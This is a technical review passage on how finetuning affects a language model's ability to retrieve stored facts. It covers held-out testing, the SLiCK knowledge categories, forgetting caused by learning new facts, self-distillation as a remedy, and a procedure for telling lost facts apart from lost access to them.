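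Changing the architecture can also help. Wang and colleagues found that a transformer that uses the same parameters in several layers could combine facts it had seen only separately. A fact stored in shared layers is available for both steps. Subramani suspects that something similar helps GPT-6 Astra, a looped transformer that passes its activations through the same layers more than once and so has several chances to retrieve a fact. Nobody has tested this explanation by training Astra with and without the loop, and differences in its training data could also account for the improvement.

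## Using the test on existing models and real facts

Developers usually want to test existing models with facts about real people and places. An experimenter can keep every question about Marie Curie out of the finetuning data, but usually cannot show that the pretraining text stated the fact being tested, or that it contained no questions about her. A correct answer may therefore come from a question in the pretraining text, and a wrong answer may only mean that the model never saw the fact.

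Testing the model on the held-out entities before and after finetuning still gives some evidence, whatever was in the pretraining text. If accuracy rises after finetuning on other entities, the finetuning taught something that applies beyond the answers it contained. But the rise doesn't show whether the model learned to retrieve facts it had read in ordinary prose or only to treat the prompt like a quiz page where it had already seen the answer.

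### Substitutes for a known pretraining text

One option is to invent entities and teach them to an existing model by further pretraining. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. Further pretraining used biographies of 2,000 of them. Finetuning questions covered 1,000 of these 2,000, and the other 1,000 were held out for the test. The remaining 1,000 people had no biographies, so finetuning questions about them would teach the model new facts.

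The table shows the percentage of correct answers about the held-out people. For the right-hand column, the researchers replaced the finetuning questions about that one attribute with questions about people who had no biographies.

| Attribute | All finetuning facts familiar | Finetuning facts for this attribute new |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9 | 25.2 |
| Death year | 65.0 | 32.2 |
| Major | 51.9 | 24.4 |
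| University | 44.2 | 17.9 |

The held-out people and their biographies were the same in both columns, so the finetuning data must have caused the difference. The left-hand column is harder to interpret. The model was trained on between 5 and 50 rewordings of each held-out person's biography, and it may not have stored all the facts. Dang and colleagues treat them all as known, but only a recitation test could show how many the model had learned. A model may also store a few thousand facts learned at the end of its training differently from facts learned throughout pretraining.

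Real facts from after the model's training data are more natural, and the original data cannot contain the questions. Jiang and colleagues used films from 2023 to test Llama-2 this way. But the original data doesn't contain the facts either, so the experimenter has to add documents that state them, which raises the same doubts about further training. Some new facts are also predictable from older ones, and developers don't always know exactly where a model's data ends. Testing the model before adding the documents shows how many questions it can already answer, but not whether those answers are recalled or guessed. The facts are also useful only for a short time, because the next generation of models will have been trained on them.

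A third option avoids further training by using only facts that the base model already gets right. A correct answer shows that the model can produce the fact, unless it is guessing from the name or giving a common answer, but it doesn't show whether pretraining included the question. A model that already answers a question correctly also has little left to learn about answering it.

### Sorting facts by how reliably the model answers

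Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, introduced a widely used way to choose such facts, called SLiCK. They put each question to the base model with ten different prompts, each beginning with four randomly chosen questions and their answers. These examples show the model what kind of answer to give, so it needs no finetuning. For each prompt, the researchers collect the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, and several more answers sampled at random according to the model's probabilities. Let g be the share of the first kind that are correct, and s the share of the sampled answers that are correct. The four categories are then:

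- HighlyKnown, if g = 1;
- MaybeKnown, if g is between 0 and 1;
- WeaklyKnown, if g = 0 but s is above 0;
- Unknown, if both are 0.

Facts near the boundary between two categories can land in either one by chance. If a model answers a question correctly with 95 percent of all possible prompts, the fact has a 60 percent chance of passing ten random ones (0.95¹⁰) and counting as HighlyKnown. Some HighlyKnown facts will therefore fail a second test even if the model hasn't changed. An experimenter should measure the starting accuracy with new prompts after sorting the facts, to avoid mistaking these failures for forgetting. The "Unknown" label is also provisional, since the model might give the answer if asked another way.

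Using these categories, Gekhman and colleagues found that the larger the share of new facts in the finetuning data, the more often the model gave wrong answers about things it had known before finetuning. Their "out-of-distribution" test asks about new relations, such as a different attribute, rather than new entities.

### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment to find out why this happens. They used real facts from four relations: the country a place is in, the capital of a country or region, the language of a creative work, and the country of origin of a creative work. They finetuned models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested them on a separate set of HighlyKnown facts from the same relations.

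After one or two passes through the data, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 93 percent of the held-out questions correctly. Then it began to learn the new facts, and its held-out accuracy fell to 78 percent. When the researchers left the new facts out of finetuning, accuracy stayed high and ended at 95.8 percent. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B lost less, ending at about 85 to 86 percent after training on both kinds of fact, compared with 95 to 97 percent after training on known facts alone.

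The remedy that Kaplan and colleagues propose is self-distillation. They first finetune the model on known facts for one pass and keep a frozen copy of it. They then continue on known and new facts together, minimising

L = L_task + λ × D,

where L_task is the usual training error, D measures how far the model's output probabilities differ from those of the frozen copy, and λ sets the weight of this penalty (here, 1). The model can still learn new answers, but it pays a price for changing its other predictions. The table compares this with other methods for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

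| Method | New facts learned | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Full finetuning, known facts only | – | 95.8 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. The method therefore helps only if the developer does not want to add facts.

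Kaplan and colleagues also trained the model on 15,000 examples of ordinary instructions and answers. They report that accuracy on held-out facts fell by 7.4 points with ordinary finetuning and by 1.7 points with self-distillation. These figures are less convincing because both measure the drop from the highest score any run reached at any time. Ordinary finetuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points compared with the model before training. The test had 229 facts, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points for a single score.

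### Why this measures retention

Held-out accuracy here mostly shows whether the model kept an ability it already had. The researchers selected facts that the base model could already give in answer to questions when the prompt included a few examples, so it had a function for retrieving them before finetuning. Finetuning could make that function work without examples, but the reported accuracy before finetuning was already roughly 93 percent, which left little room for improvement. A final score of 95.8 percent is therefore weak evidence that finetuning taught a function, and a fall to 78 percent does not show that it failed to teach one. Kaplan and colleagues likewise interpret the score as a measure of how stable the stored facts are.

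Less well-known facts leave more room for improvement. These are approximate accuracies on held-out facts in the same experiment:

| Category | Before the decline | Known and new facts | Self-distillation | Known facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 93 | 80 | 92 | 95 |
| MaybeKnown | 64 | 43 | 58 | 60 |
| WeaklyKnown | 15–17 | 14 | 13 | 4–5 |

Finetuning on known facts did not raise accuracy in the lower two categories, and it cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts by more than two thirds. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that finetuning on firmly stored facts makes the model worse at retrieving weakly stored ones. A test that included only HighlyKnown facts would not show this drop.

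An experimenter who uses real facts to test whether finetuning teaches a function needs a task on which the base model does no better than guessing. Mehri and Schütze's arbitrary labels for continents meet this condition.

### Why similar names matter

Kaplan and colleagues attribute the forgetting to interference between entities with similar internal representations. They taught the model which country each invented place was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. After a million new facts, accuracy on held-out real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 points with the identifiers.

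With 10,000 new facts, the researchers also tried names in which random pieces replaced one or two of the realistic ones. The loss grew steadily with similarity to real names:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss on held-out facts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Pieces of real names only | 0.71 | 10.3 |

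A simplified model of memory accounts for this order. Suppose the network represents each entity by a vector k. A training step on new entity j then changes the score of a possible answer about stored entity h by approximately

η × A × (k_j · k_h),

where η is the learning rate, A depends only on the answers involved, and k_j · k_h measures how much the two vectors overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan, but has little effect on an entity whose vector points in a very different direction.

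Realistic invented names make the test more like ordinary use, but teaching the model facts about them can damage what it knows about real entities. Random identifiers do less damage, but a model may not handle them as it handles names. After adding invented entities, an experimenter should check how well the model still recalls older facts before finetuning begins.

### Obscure facts and a possible shortcut

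Finetuning on facts that a model has read but stored poorly can also lower its accuracy on other facts. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found this in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, using older models with 7 billion parameters. In their most controlled experiment, every finetuning question that asked for a country had the answer "USA", those that asked for a sport had "soccer", and those that asked for an occupation had "actor". One version used well-known entities and the other used obscure ones. The test questions all had other answers.

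The model answered 20.1 percent of the test questions correctly without finetuning, 37.4 percent after finetuning on obscure entities, and 44.5 percent after finetuning on well-known ones. None of the test answers occurred in finetuning, so the model could not have reached these scores by repeating answers from the finetuning data. Even finetuning on a set with one answer per relation helped it answer other questions.

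Ghosal and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortcut. A model can learn to answer "actor" by using what it stored about the person, or by associating the word "occupation" with "actor" regardless of the person. If it stored little about the person, this association reduces the training error more. Training then shifts attention from the name to the words shared by all occupation questions. The model also ignores names more often in other questions, and gives a plausible answer instead of the one it stored. The researchers proved that this can happen in a one-layer transformer. In a Llama model, they found that attention to the name was lower after finetuning on obscure entities.

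Some of the obscure facts may have been new to the real models. But in a small simulation, the model had seen every fact in pretraining and could recite them all. Finetuning on popular facts still gave about 10 percent higher accuracy than finetuning on obscure ones. The difference shrank with longer pretraining, which fits the idea that weak storage causes the problem.

Finetuning can also make a model lose correct answers by changing how likely it is to give each answer overall. Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, describe a model that correctly named Moscow as the birthplace of Marat Makhmutov before finetuning, but answered "Baku" after finetuning on data in which Moscow and Baku were equally common answers.

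Baku is rarely the answer to such questions, so finetuning on it as often as on Moscow made the model too likely to give it as an answer. The model may not have forgotten anything about Makhmutov. In tests with the language model T5, finetuning raised average accuracy from 35.2 to 51.9 percent when the training and test answers were similarly distributed. When the two sets shared no answers, accuracy fell from 19.5 to 18.0 percent. An experimenter can look for this bias by counting how many of the new wrong answers are common in the finetuning data.

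### Lost facts and lost access

Models can also fail on old facts when the format does not change from statements to questions. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on biographies of 64,000 invented people and then on those of 1,000 to 16,000 new ones. They tested its knowledge by having it complete biographies in wordings it had not seen for that person. Accuracy on the original people dropped within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. The drop was larger with more new people, and mixing in biographies of the original people only partly prevented it.

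Further training on familiar people did not cause the same rapid loss. In another run, the model had been trained often on 8,000 people and rarely on 120,000 others, and had learned roughly half the facts about the second group. Training on that group alone raised accuracy on it to nearly 70 percent, without a sudden drop in accuracy on the first group. The rapid loss therefore seems to come more from new entities than from continued training itself.

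Zucchet and colleagues think the damage is in the feed-forward layers, which store much of a model's factual knowledge. The model's attention patterns barely changed, and a small network with no attention layers showed similar forgetting. But Dang and colleagues found that attention to people's names fell along with accuracy on questions. The results may not conflict, because finetuning on questions can disturb how a model processes a question, while further training on biographies disturbs the stored facts.

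Even a severe drop in accuracy does not prove that the model has lost the facts. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pretrained a model on 100,000 invented people, finetuned it on questions about them, and then finetuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the first token of answers about the original people fell from nearly 100 to about 10 percent in the first 150 steps of this second finetuning. The researchers then retrained copies of the model from different points in the second finetuning on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half, this time requiring the whole answer to be correct. The copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100 percent, and the copy from the end recovered to 96 percent.

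Most of the information had therefore survived, but the model could no longer use it to answer questions. The recovery test does not show whether the model recovered facts from the biographies or memorised answers, because it had already trained on questions about everyone in the original group. Testing recovery on people who had never appeared in any questions would distinguish these possibilities.

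### Separating a missing function from a forgotten fact

A low held-out score after finetuning can mean that the model never learned to retrieve the facts, or that it forgot them along the way. The following procedure combines the checks above to tell these apart:

1. Before finetuning, test the held-out facts both as questions and as unfinished statements. Use new prompts, not the ones that sorted the facts.
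2. Divide the other entities into a training group and a recovery group. Use only facts that the base model knows, so that learning new facts cannot cause the forgetting.
3. Save copies of the model during finetuning, especially in the first few hundred steps, and repeat both tests on each copy.
4. Repeat the finetuning with LoRA, and compare copies that have reached the same training accuracy.
5. If either held-out score falls, briefly finetune a copy on questions about the recovery group and test the held-out entities again.

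| Answers to held-out questions | Recitation of held-out facts | After retraining on the recovery group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low throughout | High throughout | Still low | Finetuning never taught a function that reaches these facts |
| High, then low | High throughout | High | The model lost the function but kept the facts |
| High, then low | High, then low | High | The facts survived, but the model could no longer reach them |
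| High, then low | High, then low | Still low | The model probably lost the facts |
| Low throughout | Low throughout | Still low | The model probably never stored the facts |

The first row alone does not show that finetuning caused the problem, because the cause may be how the model stored the facts, as with single biographies. Probing the names before finetuning can help distinguish these two causes.

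The comparison with LoRA is useful mainly when LoRA and full finetuning give different results. If both versions learn the training answers equally well but only full finetuning lowers recitation, the larger changes to the parameters probably caused the forgetting. If both versions recite the facts and fail on the questions, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. But LoRA can cause forgetting too, because its correction also changes the model's answers. In the experiment of Kaplan and colleagues, full finetuning on new facts lowered held-out accuracy compared with training on known facts alone, and LoRA with rank 64 recovered only about 30 percent of that loss. The experimenter therefore has to run the recitation test with the correction applied, since without it the test would measure the original model again.
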